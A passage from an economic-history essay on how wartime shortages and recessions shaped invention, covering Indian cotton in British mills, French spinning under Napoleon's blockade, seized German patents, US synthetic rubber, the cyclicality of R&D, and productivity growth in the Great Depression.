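| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 2.00 |

If the elasticity is above 1, relative spending on Indian cotton rises and inventors work on machines for it. If it is below 1, the price of Indian cotton falls so far that relative spending on it drops, and inventors work on getting more out of the scarce American cotton. If it is above 2, the new machines raise demand so much that Indian cotton becomes more expensive relative to American cotton than it was before the war, even though there is more of it.

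Firms seem unable to replace energy easily at first. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found that American producers could substitute very little capital or labour for energy in the short run. Energy-saving technology began to advance rapidly when the oil shocks of the 1970s arrived.

### Indian cotton in British mills

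In 1860 Britain bought 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the American South and 17 per cent from India. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the North blockaded Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short time. India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74 per cent in 1862.

Indian cotton was hard to use because it arrived full of dirt and leaves, its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the American saw gins that removed seeds cut the fibres short. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used the episode to test the theory because British inventors had not caused the war and the British government hardly intervened in the market.

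In a 2014 draft of the article, Hanlon sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening and beating the fibre, and devices for removing dirt during carding (combing the fibres straight). Before the war they accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the patents. Their share passed 15 per cent during the war, peaked in 1863 and fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. A difference-in-differences comparison with the other 19 types implies that the war roughly tripled patenting in the three. The number of patents that inventors later paid to renew, a sign of value, also increased, but this result is less certain because the comparison covers so few types of machine.

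The first changes were simple. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, received orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. It had made no gins before the war but then went through four gin designs in about four years.

The new machines seem to have reduced the waste from Indian cotton. Hanlon estimated that mills lost 22 per cent of its weight in 1862, and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent in 1866–68. The waste rate for other cotton, about 10 per cent, hardly changed. This roughly fits a change in the direction of innovation, and patents outside preparation and spinning did not increase.

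Prices moved as the theory predicts when the elasticity of substitution is high. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton early in the war, but from October 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above the pre-war level for about a decade. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively plentiful, but their relative prices mostly stayed low. Each had supplied only about 3 per cent of British imports, too little to be worth inventors' effort. Estimates of the elasticity range from just under 2 to above 5.5 and are too imprecise to confirm the theory. Hanlon also allows that machine makers may simply have improved their designs through experience of building them.

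### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin many threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. French spies and manufacturers obtained designs and recruited some British workers, but Britain banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers. French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

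In 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods, hoping to damage Britain's economy. His army enforced the ban fairly well in the north. In the south, British merchants smuggled goods through Gibraltar and Malta, and after the Spanish revolt of 1808 they could also send them overland through Spain. Northern France was therefore much better protected from British yarn than southern France, for reasons that had nothing to do with cotton.

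The 2015 working paper version of Juhász (2018), *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district), counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres, with the largest proportional increases in the north-west. Juhász then compared the growth of mechanised spinning between 1803 and 1812 in 88 departments.

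The number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, mostly in the north. A department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more spindles per head than one at the 25th, by about as much as the average department's whole capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no such pattern. Each extra spindle that protection had brought by 1812 was associated with two to three more in 1840 and five to six more in 1887, while spinning in the south almost disappeared. Industrial output per head was higher in the protected departments in 1860, but the difference was not detectable from 1896 onwards.

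Exports are better evidence for the whole country than these comparisons between departments. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 per cent of its exports.

France kept its ban on British cloth until 1860, so protection did not end with the blockade. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a post on the economic history blog Pseudoerasmus (2016), suggested that this long protection helped keep French cotton backward. In the late 1850s French spinners produced about 40 per cent as much per worker as British ones, and French yarn and cloth cost about 25 per cent more even though wages were over a third lower. Juhász replied that it is hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early without protection.

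Both claims can be true, because the blockade helped French firms adopt British machines without taking them to the technological frontier. Juhász also found that the protected departments did not shift to more modern types of machine than the others. She told Smith (2018), in the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that the case for such protection really holds only for countries behind the frontier.

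### Seized German patents

American chemistry had a similar gap in 1914. German firms had received 70 per cent of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds (carbon-based chemicals such as dyes and many drugs) between 1900 and 1910. After the United States entered the First World War, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the government later confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. From 1919 the new Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms at low prices.

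*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) divides almost 130,000 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. In 336 of them, American firms had received at least one licence. After the war, American inventors took out about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed field than in the others, a gain of 20 to 25 per cent. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such gain. Firms chose which patents to license and may have favoured fields with good prospects. But the estimated gain remains when the analysis uses all the patents that firms could have licensed, rather than only those they did.

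The full gain came eight or nine years after licensing began, and in the 1930s licensed fields had nearly 60 per cent more American patents a year. A licence did not give a firm the skill to use the patent. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the German patent. BASF had left vital details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it. Du Pont gained about four times as much from its own licences as from those of other firms, which suggests that much of the learning came from making the products.

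The confiscation does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* that the American licences were associated with a 28 per cent rise in invention in Germany.

### Synthetic rubber

The United States lost 97 per cent of its natural rubber supply when Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and then the rest of South-East Asia's rubber plantations. Britain in 1861 could at least buy Indian cotton, but the United States had no comparable source of rubber. About 70 per cent of the rubber Americans used went into tyres.

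Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, *Time* reported that *Fortune* saw no serious danger of a rubber famine because synthetics were on the way. The chemistry was well understood. Germany already made a general-purpose synthetic rubber from butadiene and styrene, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights under an agreement with Germany's IG Farben. American firms already sold styrene, but nobody in the country made butadiene commercially.

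In *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, Field (2026) blames much of the delay on Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's emergency lending. Standard Oil had a plan ready in November 1940. Jones cancelled it in February 1941 because he did not want to waste public money on expensive plants. He then offered only small trial plants, with no money for butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

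The first one opened in April 1943, fourteen months after the fall of Singapore. The government originally planned to make all the butadiene from petroleum, as Standard Oil wanted, and only later let some plants use alcohol, which was easy to make from surplus grain. The three big alcohol plants opened in 1943 and soon exceeded their planned capacity. The three largest petroleum plants started only in 1944 and ran below theirs. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had supplied 76 per cent of all butadiene. Petroleum was a poor choice for an emergency, but it was the cheaper raw material in the long run and became the basis of a successful post-war industry.

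American rubber consumption fell from 781,000 long tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942 (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms) and did not approach its earlier level until 1944. To save tyres, the government imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol, even though the country as a whole had plenty. These measures made it harder for people to get to work. The last stage of tyre making also took up to a third more labour with synthetic rubber. Field concludes that the rubber shortage worsened the wartime fall in manufacturing productivity.

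Natural rubber remained essential even when synthetic rubber was plentiful, because manufacturers had to blend the two for almost every product, and aircraft tyres needed natural rubber alone. In 1944 unusable stocks of synthetic rubber piled up while the stockpile of natural rubber, which had been 634,000 long tons in April 1942, fell to 94,000.

Field calculates that buying more natural rubber before the war would have been much cheaper than making synthetic rubber. The synthetic rubber programme made about 3 billion pounds. The same amount of natural rubber would have cost $600 million at the pre-war price of 20 cents a pound, plus about $180 million to store. The 51 synthetic plants cost about $700 million to build and, by Field's estimate, $1,460 million to run for two years.

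The purchase would have exceeded a full year of American imports, so it might well have raised the price, as Jones argued after the war. But even at 40 cents a pound, it would have cost about $1.4 billion, compared with almost $2.2 billion for the plants. This comparison slightly understates the programme's value, because a stockpile would not have left the country with a new industry.

American Affairs, a policy journal, presents the US synthetic rubber programme as a model for building essential supply chains quickly. Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, had already pointed out its shortcomings. The programme built an industry in about two years, but it started from known chemistry, had government money, and came too late to prevent the shortage.

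### Why some substitutes failed

The United States also tried to grow its own rubber. Guayule, a desert shrub, supplied the raw material for 19 per cent of American rubber goods in 1910. In 1930 Major Dwight D. Eisenhower recommended subsidising 400,000 acres of it, enough for about 71,000 long tons of rubber a year, but the government did nothing. Congress voted $45 million for guayule in March 1942. The plants take four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of them under before they had yielded much.

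Extra money could not make the shrubs grow faster, but it could speed up the building of chemical plants. Even factories take time to become productive, though. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) found that French cotton mills went through trial and error in organising production before the new machines raised their productivity.

Henry Ford had plenty of time and money to grow rubber but lacked the necessary knowledge. From 1928 his company planted rubber trees in the Brazilian Amazon, where leaf blight, a fungal disease, attacked them. A second plantation also struggled, because the trees that resisted the blight yielded little rubber. The company sold both in 1945, after losing about $20 million. Wild rubber from Latin America did little better as a replacement. Officials had predicted 120,000 long tons for 1944 but received 32,800.

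A substitute also needs inputs of its own. The synthetic rubber programme competed with other war industries for boilers, valves and stainless steel, and its petroleum plants used a refinery by-product that could also go into aviation fuel. French spinners, by contrast, could still import raw cotton, though at a much higher price. Napoleon disliked depending on imports, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax, which grew in France. The engineer Philippe de Girard patented one the same year, but French mills went on spinning cotton.

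Protection from imports does less to encourage substitutes when there are few buyers, which is one reason US export controls on AI chips may have a different effect in a market as large as China's than in a small one. Even when the American government bought rubber for an entire war economy, synthetic rubber did not fully replace natural rubber. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States rushed to buy natural rubber despite having a large synthetic rubber industry and abundant raw materials for it.

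## Why research and business renewal change in recessions

Wartime shortages of cotton and rubber gave inventors a reason to look for substitutes, but in a recession materials are usually plentiful and firms run short of customers and credit. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that recessions help innovation because new methods drive out old ones. Later economists added that research takes people away from making goods, and a firm loses less by moving them when it cannot sell many goods anyway. On this opportunity-cost theory, firms should do more research in a slump.

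Measured spending on research and development (R&D) mostly weakens in recessions. Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, shows that growth in American companies' R&D declined in nearly every recession year before 1980. The timing has been less consistent since then, and in 1991 R&D spending slowed only after the recession had ended. Vukotić, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia (2025), in *Innovation During Challenging Times*, found a correlation of 0.42 between R&D spending and GDP over the business cycle from 1947 to 2019. The correlation was nearly twice as strong for swings lasting 10 to 20 years, so R&D spending follows long weak periods more closely than short recessions.

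Governments do not generally make up for the fall in business R&D during recessions. Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises*, found that public R&D in 28 OECD countries was also procyclical on average between 1995 and 2017, though its response varied with the phase of the cycle.

### Why a slump should be the cheap time for research

A hypothetical firm's engineers can spend a year either on production or on developing a new product. Production would add 100 to the firm's income in a boom year but only 60 in a slump year. The new product goes on sale in the year they develop it, and earns 70 in each boom year and 20 in each slump year. Booms and slumps last two years each. After two years, a rival may bring out something better and take all the sales.

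| | Develop at the start of a boom | Develop at the start of a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Income given up | 100 | 60 |
| Earnings if no rival appears for four years | 180 | 180 |
| Net gain | 80 | 120 |
| Earnings if a rival takes over after two years | 140 | 40 |
| Net gain | 40 | −20 |

A firm without a rival does better to wait for a slump to do its research, as the opportunity-cost theory predicts. The theory assumes that people can move between research and production, but a chemist may be of little use on an assembly line. Barlevy replies that about 40 per cent of R&D wages go to support staff, who can move more easily.

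### Shortage of credit

A firm may be unable to pay for research in a slump, even if it knows that a slump is the best time to do it. Suppose a project would gain the firm 120, but the firm must pay its engineers 50 before the product earns anything. In a boom year, the firm has 80 in cash from its other business. In a slump year it has only 20, and if the bank refuses to lend the other 30, the firm gives up the project.

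Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, studied 13,000 French firms between 1994 and 2004. Firms that could borrow freely did more R&D in bad times. The tighter a firm's credit, the more its R&D rose and fell with the economy. This happened only in sectors that depend heavily on outside finance or have few tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, that a bank can take as security. In firms with tight credit, R&D fell sharply in recessions and did not rise proportionally in the booms that followed.

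American evidence fits the credit explanation less well. Barlevy looked at listed companies that should have had little trouble paying for research because they had at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million. Their R&D followed GDP even more closely than that of listed companies in general. He adds that retraining staff, reorganising and upgrading machines can cost as much as research, yet firms tend to do these things when demand is weak. If credit were the whole explanation, firms should put these off too. However, cash is an imperfect sign of easy credit, since a firm may hold it because it expects trouble borrowing.

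Vukotić and colleagues studied this question using the timing of patent grants. The median American patent is granted about three years after application, so whether the grant comes in a boom or a recession is largely a matter of chance. The researchers valued each patent by how much the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted it, and added up these values for each quarter. After a quarter with unusually valuable patents, companies with plenty of cash, little debt and a low risk of default raised their investment and R&D, most strongly in recessions. Heavily indebted companies cut back. Many of the companies that responded had no patents of their own, so companies across whole industries seem to have learned of new opportunities from the grants.

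Companies that found it hard to raise money by selling shares increased their investment the most. Many of them did a lot of research, and Vukotić and colleagues think the publicity around new patents made investors more willing to buy their shares.

Innovation also seems to rise and fall less with the economy in more productive firms, according to *Heterogeneous Firms, Growth and the Long Shadows of Business Cycles* (Benedetti-Fasil, Impullitti and colleagues, 2024).

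### The risk that rivals take over

The last two rows of the table illustrate Barlevy's explanation. If a rival will overtake the product after two years, the firm loses 20 by developing it in a slump and gains 40 by developing it in a boom, even though development costs more in a boom. Once an inventor publishes or sells a new idea, others can build on it, so the inventor's profits come mainly in the first years and depend on the state of the economy then. Buying a better machine that already exists does not help rivals in this way, which would explain why firms time the two kinds of spending differently.

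The explanation works only if profits swing more than the cost of research. In Barlevy's simplest model they do not, and firms still do more research in slumps. He then adds fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it sells. A firm with sales of 100, materials that cost 60 per cent of sales, and fixed costs of 30 makes a profit of 10. If sales fall by 10 per cent, profit falls to 90 − 54 − 30 = 6, a drop of 40 per cent. With large enough fixed costs, research in the model rises in booms and falls in slumps.

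The firm's choice is then bad for the country. Customers go on benefiting from an idea after a rival improves it, so its value to them doesn't depend on when it is developed, and developing it costs less in a slump. Barlevy estimated that this bad timing makes recessions three times as harmful to society as Robert Lucas had calculated in 1987. Lucas had counted only people's dislike of uneven consumption, and his figure was very small. In the published version, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), Barlevy accepts that other forces may make some procyclical research desirable but argues that there is probably too much of it.

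If Barlevy is right, research should be most procyclical where products soon go out of date and patents give little protection. Kira Fabrizio and Ulya Tsolmon reported this pattern in 2014, but a later check of the data did not support it. Van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues found in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* (2018) that the 2014 study had entered missing R&D figures as zeros in 38 per cent of its 71,264 observations. A company missing one year's figure therefore appeared to have stopped its research that year and restarted it the next.

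Without the false zeros, R&D still rose and fell with output, but less strongly. When an industry's output grew one percentage point faster, its companies' R&D grew about 0.09 points faster instead of 0.16. How quickly products went out of date and how well patents worked no longer made a clear difference to this pattern. Dependence on outside finance did, although the result was not statistically significant when each company was allowed its own trend. The evidence is therefore stronger for credit limits than for fear of rivals, but credit limits do not easily explain why companies with plenty of cash also cut research.

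### More exploratory research

When companies spend less on research, invention does not necessarily fall in proportion. Vukotić and colleagues found almost no correlation between GDP and the number of patent applications (−0.01), although the economist Zvi Griliches had concluded in 1990 that patents, like research spending, rise and fall with the economy. Companies may cut the projects least likely to produce patents, and may also change the kind of research they do.

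In *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy* (2019), Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming distinguish between exploitation, which improves technology a firm already knows, and exploration, which tries something new to the firm. Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 35 per cent chance of success in the first year, but if it succeeds, the firm expects it to work 90 per cent of the time the next year. If it fails, the firm goes back to the familiar method. A success earns 100 in a boom and 40 in a slump. Next year is equally likely to be either, so a success then is worth 70 on average.

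| | Familiar method, two years | New method, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting in a boom | 50 + 35 = 85 | 35 + 45 = 80 |
| Starting in a slump | 20 + 35 = 55 | 14 + 45 = 59 |

Learning the new method is worth about 10 to the firm next year, whether it learns in a boom or a slump. Learning it costs the firm 15 in this year's earnings during a boom but only 6 during a slump, so the firm tries it in the slump.

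To test the idea, Manso and colleagues used the patents of listed American companies from 1958 to 2008. They compared the technical classes of each company's new patents each year with those of its patents from the previous five years. Their score is 0 if the mix of classes is the same and 1 if the classes do not overlap. A company that had patented only in radio and then divided its patents equally between radio and chemicals would score about 0.29. Scores rose when an industry's output contracted and fell when it expanded, and the effect was stronger in industries that swing more with the economy. In the 2019 version it was also stronger for companies with easier access to finance. The abstract of the published article, *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle* (Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming, 2022), includes the result on industries but not the one on finance.

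The score shows only whether a field was new to the company, so some of this exploration may have been adoption of technology that others already used. The score may also exaggerate exploration if a company takes out few patents in a bad year, because three patents are more likely than a hundred to have an unusual mix of fields. Manso and colleagues report, however, that alternative measures gave similar results.

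Manso and colleagues go further and conclude from their model that an economy with booms and slumps can be better off than a stable one, because firms adapt their research to each phase. They could not test this conclusion, which assumes that people do not mind risk. Barlevy's model leads to the opposite view of recessions because in it rivals take most of the later profits from an idea, while in the model of Manso and colleagues a firm that explores successfully keeps the gains.

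### Cleansing

Recessions also change which firms and plants survive. In *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (1994), Caballero and Hammour assume that a plant keeps the technology from the year it was built. Newer plants are therefore more productive, and when demand and prices fall, the oldest plants are the first to lose money and close.

They also show why this may not happen. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, and each year firms open 10 new ones and close the 10 oldest. Demand then falls, and the industry needs five fewer plants. If firms still open 10 plants, they must close 15 old ones, and the average plant becomes more modern. If they open only five, they close the usual 10, and the other old plants are "insulated" from the recession. The outcome depends on whether building quickly raises the cost of each plant. If it doesn't, firms can easily stop building during the slump and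 catch up later. If it does, they prefer to build steadily through the slump, and the old plants close.

In American manufacturing, job losses varied much more over the business cycle than job creation did, which suggests that old plants had little protection from downturns. Caballero and Hammour cite the car industry in the 1930s as an example. Many smaller plants still relied on skilled craftsmen who built cars largely by hand, and these plants were the most likely to close, usually for good. Between 1929 and 1931, 60 car plants closed and 13 opened.

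An economy can renew itself more slowly even if closures jump during a recession, because closures and openings may both be unusually low afterwards. If 10 extra plants close in a slump but the recovery brings 15 fewer replacements than usual, renewal has slowed overall. Caballero and Hammour concluded in a later paper, *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, that recessions reduce restructuring when the recovery is included, and that this probably leaves society worse off.

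### Scarring

Recessions can also do lasting damage by keeping people and money from moving to better uses. Barlevy made this argument about workers in 2002. People often find work that suits them by changing jobs, but there are few vacancies in a slump, so they stay where they are even if they would produce more elsewhere. Lisa Kahn and Erika McEntarfer studied American records that link workers to their employers and found that recessions bring workers little benefit, according to *Pulling up the "job ladder"*, an article from Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation.

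Min Ouyang argued in 2009 that a recession can close excellent young firms before anyone, including the firms themselves, knows they are excellent, because finding out takes some years of trading. Suppose five of every 10 new firms would turn out to be excellent. In normal times all 10 last long enough to find out, and the five excellent firms remain. If a recession closes four of the 10 early, about two of those would have been excellent, so only three excellent firms remain. The industry's average productivity is then lower for as long as the two lost firms would have lasted. When Ouyang fitted a model of this kind to American manufacturing, this "scarring" effect appeared likely to outweigh the "cleansing" effect, in which recessions raise average productivity by closing weak firms.

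Credit can also change which firms close. In a 2003 paper, Barlevy argued that the most productive firms may be the most exposed to a credit shortage because they need to borrow more, so a shortage could close them while less productive firms survive. In Sophie Osotimehin and Francesco Pappadà's model, by contrast, productive firms can survive with less money of their own. A credit shortage still closes some firms that are more productive than survivors, but the recession raises average productivity overall. A study of Colombian plants by Marcela Eslava and colleagues supported Barlevy's concern that tight credit distorts which plants close.

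### The Great Recession and earlier slumps

Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2014), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, compared the American recession of 2007–09 with earlier ones. They used Census Bureau records on manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010, with 2.2 million yearly observations. They calculated each plant's total factor productivity (TFP) relative to its industry that year. They measured how productivity affected a plant's growth and its chance of closing, and whether these effects changed when unemployment rose in the plant's state.

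In a normal year, employment grew about 11 percentage points faster at plants with productivity one standard deviation above their industry's average than at plants one standard deviation below it, counting closures. In recessions before 2007, the gap passed 15 points where unemployment had risen by three points. In the Great Recession, it was about 12 points after the same rise in unemployment. The gap shrank as local conditions got worse in the Great Recession, whereas it had widened in earlier recessions.

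Foster and colleagues also estimated how much the movement of jobs from less to more productive plants raised manufacturing productivity in a year:

| Rise in state unemployment | Before the Great Recession | In the Great Recession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 1 percentage point | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 percentage points | 2.9% | 2.1% |

A sharp recession before 2007 added about 0.8 per cent to manufacturing productivity in a year, beyond the normal gain. In the Great Recession, a slump of the same severity added nothing extra. Unproductive plants were still more likely to close than productive ones, but the gap was no wider than in an ordinary year.

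Private firms also created and destroyed fewer jobs relative to employment. The two together equalled 28 per cent of employment in 2009, compared with 35 per cent in 1983. Part of that drop reflects a decades-long decline. But a fall in new jobs also accounted for more of the net job losses, about three-fifths after 2007 compared with about a fifth in earlier contractions. This is much like the case in which firms stop opening new plants and the old ones survive.

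Foster and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they suspect the financial collapse because the change was largest among young firms, which probably suffered most from the loss of credit. However, the estimates for young firms alone are imprecise. The study measures productivity using sales revenue, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive. The estimated gains cover only existing plants and leave out productivity improvements within them.

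### When each effect should dominate

The condition of the banks is probably the most important factor. If demand falls but sound firms can still borrow, they can use the quiet period for exploratory research, and most of the plants that close will be weak ones. American manufacturing before 2007 and the French firms with easy credit fit this description. When banks are in trouble, young firms and firms without buildings or machines to offer as security have to cut research or close, however good their prospects. Independent inventors in the 1930s had even fewer resources. Damaged banks can also keep weak firms open by continuing to lend to them, as some did after 2008.

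The length of the slump should matter too. A company with savings can keep a research team together through one bad year but perhaps not through five, and new firms run out of money sooner. Long slumps also keep workers longer in jobs that suit them badly. These effects fit the evidence that R&D and GDP are more closely linked over periods of 10 to 20 years than over shorter ones, although weak research may partly be causing the slow growth.

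Even where cleansing works well, the gain is modest. An extra 0.8 per cent in manufacturing productivity is a one-time gain, and it is small compared with the output a country usually loses in a year when unemployment rises by three points. Losses from cancelled research take much longer to appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity responded to changes in American civilian research budgets only after several years, so figures for the first years after a recession may include most of the benefit from closing weak plants and little of the loss from cancelled research.

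## The Great Depression

The Great Depression combined a long slump with a banking collapse, conditions that should be the most harmful to research and young firms. Output in the United States fell by about a quarter, and almost a third of American banks suspended business. Yet Field (2003) argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable period of the country's economic history.

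Field argued that in the years to 1941, businesses adopted new methods so widely that total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster than between any other two peacetime business peaks of the century. He also argued that researchers built up a stock of inventions that companies had barely begun to use by 1941, and that these inventions contributed to the growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Economists can test the first claim with productivity statistics, but it is much harder to trace post-war growth back to the inventions of the 1930s.

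### Why the period ends in 1941

The main source on early American productivity is a 1961 book by the economist John Kendrick. By his figures, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929 but by only 1.6 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937.

Field objected to using 1937 as an end year because TFP rises and falls with the business cycle. Unemployment was 14.3 per cent in 1937, compared with 3.2 per cent in 1929, so the comparison was between a weak economy and a strong one. Unemployment was slightly higher in 1940 than in 1937. By 1941 it had fallen to 9.9 per cent, or about 6 per cent if people on government relief work count as employed. Field treats 1941 as a peacetime year, as he does when comparing it with 1948, because little of the war spending had yet taken place.

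Kendrick's own data show total factor productivity (TFP) growing by 2.27 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. Combined with the figure for 1929 to 1937, this implies growth of roughly 3.5 per cent a year between 1937 and 1941. Some of that must have come from firms putting idle machines back to work. This is a reason to avoid 1937 as an end year, but not to distrust 1941, since a full recovery only returns the economy to the conditions of 1929.

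### What improved

The gains reached well beyond manufacturing. These are Field's calculations of yearly TFP growth from Kendrick's data:

| | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business outside farming | 2.02% | 2.31% | 1.29% |
| Electricity companies | 2.51% | 5.55% | 5.87% |
| Railways | 1.63% | 2.91% | 2.56% |
| Telephones | 1.60% | 2.01% | 0.53% |

Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, gives three main reasons for the progress: factory electrification, company research and public works.

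In an older factory, one large engine drove overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Putting a small electric motor on each machine let managers arrange the work in a sensible order, often in a single-storey building. Most factories made this change in the 1920s, and the rest completed it in the 1930s.

Research grew even in the worst years of the slump, although research spending usually weakens along with output. American manufacturers employed 6,274 research scientists and engineers in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. They founded an average of 73 laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, compared with 66 a year between 1919 and 1928. Du Pont's chemists discovered nylon and Teflon in the 1930s. These products were too new to have raised productivity much by 1941, so they are better evidence of a stock of unused inventions than of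 productivity growth.

Governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5 per cent of the private capital stock in 1929 to 10.7 per cent in 1941, partly because private firms were investing so little. Better roads made lorries more useful and let shops and warehouses serve larger areas.

The railways had no money for expansion, and their capital stock shrank after 1931. They raised productivity by reorganising what they already had. Field argues that the lack of finance pushed them to look for these improvements.

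### Remeasuring the 1930s

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, rebuilt Kendrick's estimates for 1899 to 1941. They added industries he had not measured separately, including construction, finance and shops, raising the share of the private economy covered in detail from 54 to 78 per cent. They also changed how they counted labour and capital.

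Kendrick allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for rising education within each occupation. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent by 1938. If workers with a high-school diploma earn 30 per cent more than others, and their share of all hours rises from 20 to 30 per cent, labour input rises by almost 3 per cent with no change in total hours, assuming wages reflect what workers can produce. In a calculation that counts only hours, the extra output would appear as TFP growth.

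For capital, Bakker and colleagues weighted each asset by what it would cost to rent for a year. A machine that wears out in ten years then counts for more, per dollar of its price, than a building that lasts fifty. The new estimates divide the same growth in output per hour differently:

| Contribution to growth in output per hour, 1929–41 (percentage points a year) | Kendrick | Bakker and colleagues |
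|---|---|---|
| More and better capital | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Better-qualified labour | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| TFP | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| Total (differences due to rounding) | 2.48 | 2.48 |

The lower figure would not change the ranking if the same corrections lowered every other period equally. But official post-war statistics already allow for education and for the rental value of capital. Kendrick's methods give a higher TFP figure for the post-war years too, so setting his figure for the 1930s beside official figures for the 1950s favours the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues designed their estimates to match the official method, which gives this series for the whole private economy:

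| Period | TFP growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93% |
| 1909–19 | 0.64% |
| 1919–29 | 1.63% |
| 1929–41 | 1.86% |
| 1948–60 | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | 2.21% |
| 1973–89 | 0.48% |
| 1989–2000 | 0.97% |
| 2000–07 | 1.44% |

The 1930s rank third for growth in total factor productivity (TFP), behind both post-war periods but ahead of every earlier one. In manufacturing, however, TFP grew about twice as fast in the 1920s as in the 1930s.

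Before these estimates appeared, Field had adjusted the figure in the other direction, upward. In a 2011 book, he argued that productivity in 1941 was artificially low because the economy was still not at full employment. In his data, each extra point of unemployment went with TFP about 0.92 per cent lower. Unemployment in 1941 was 6.1 points above its 1948 level, so full employment would have raised TFP by 6.1 × 0.92 ≈ 5.6 per cent. Spread over twelve years, that adds almost half a point a year to TFP growth.

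Bakker and colleagues reject the adjustment. Counting relief workers as employed cuts the unemployment gap to just over two percentage points, and the correction to 0.17 points a year. They doubt that even this smaller correction is justified, because hourly pay in manufacturing rose by 10.6 per cent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already competing for workers. In 2013 Field adopted a newer official output series, which would add 0.23 points. Bakker and colleagues reject it too, because its method of linking prices from year to year can mislead when prices swing widely.

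Of the single changes considered, only Field's full cyclical correction would put the 1930s back in first place. The smaller correction and the newer output series together would also do so, but narrowly (1.86 + 0.17 + 0.23 = 2.26). Adjusting for Gordon's view that firms kept old equipment in use for longer during the Depression would lower the figure by 0.18. The ranking therefore depends on a few tenths of a point, and the evidence that the 1930s rank first is weaker than the evidence that growth was fast.

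In his 2026 article, Field still argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century. He puts TFP growth outside farming at almost 3 per cent a year, close to his 2013 estimate of 2.97 per cent, which included both the newer output series and a cyclical correction. He does not discuss the new estimates in the article. In 2003 he had partly anticipated the argument about education, noting that Gordon's adjustments for the workforce lowered growth by almost the same amount in 1928–50 as in 1950–64.

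### Bank failures and company research

The banking collapse could still have harmed research despite fast growth across the economy. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, followed 2,064 companies with research laboratories, which took out more than 140,000 patents between 1920 and 1938. American banks could not open branches across state lines, so even large companies borrowed partly from local banks. When those banks closed, a company could lose both its credit and its deposits. Chrysler's cash fell by about $10 million in the year to March 1933, $6.5 million of it as a direct result of the banking crisis.

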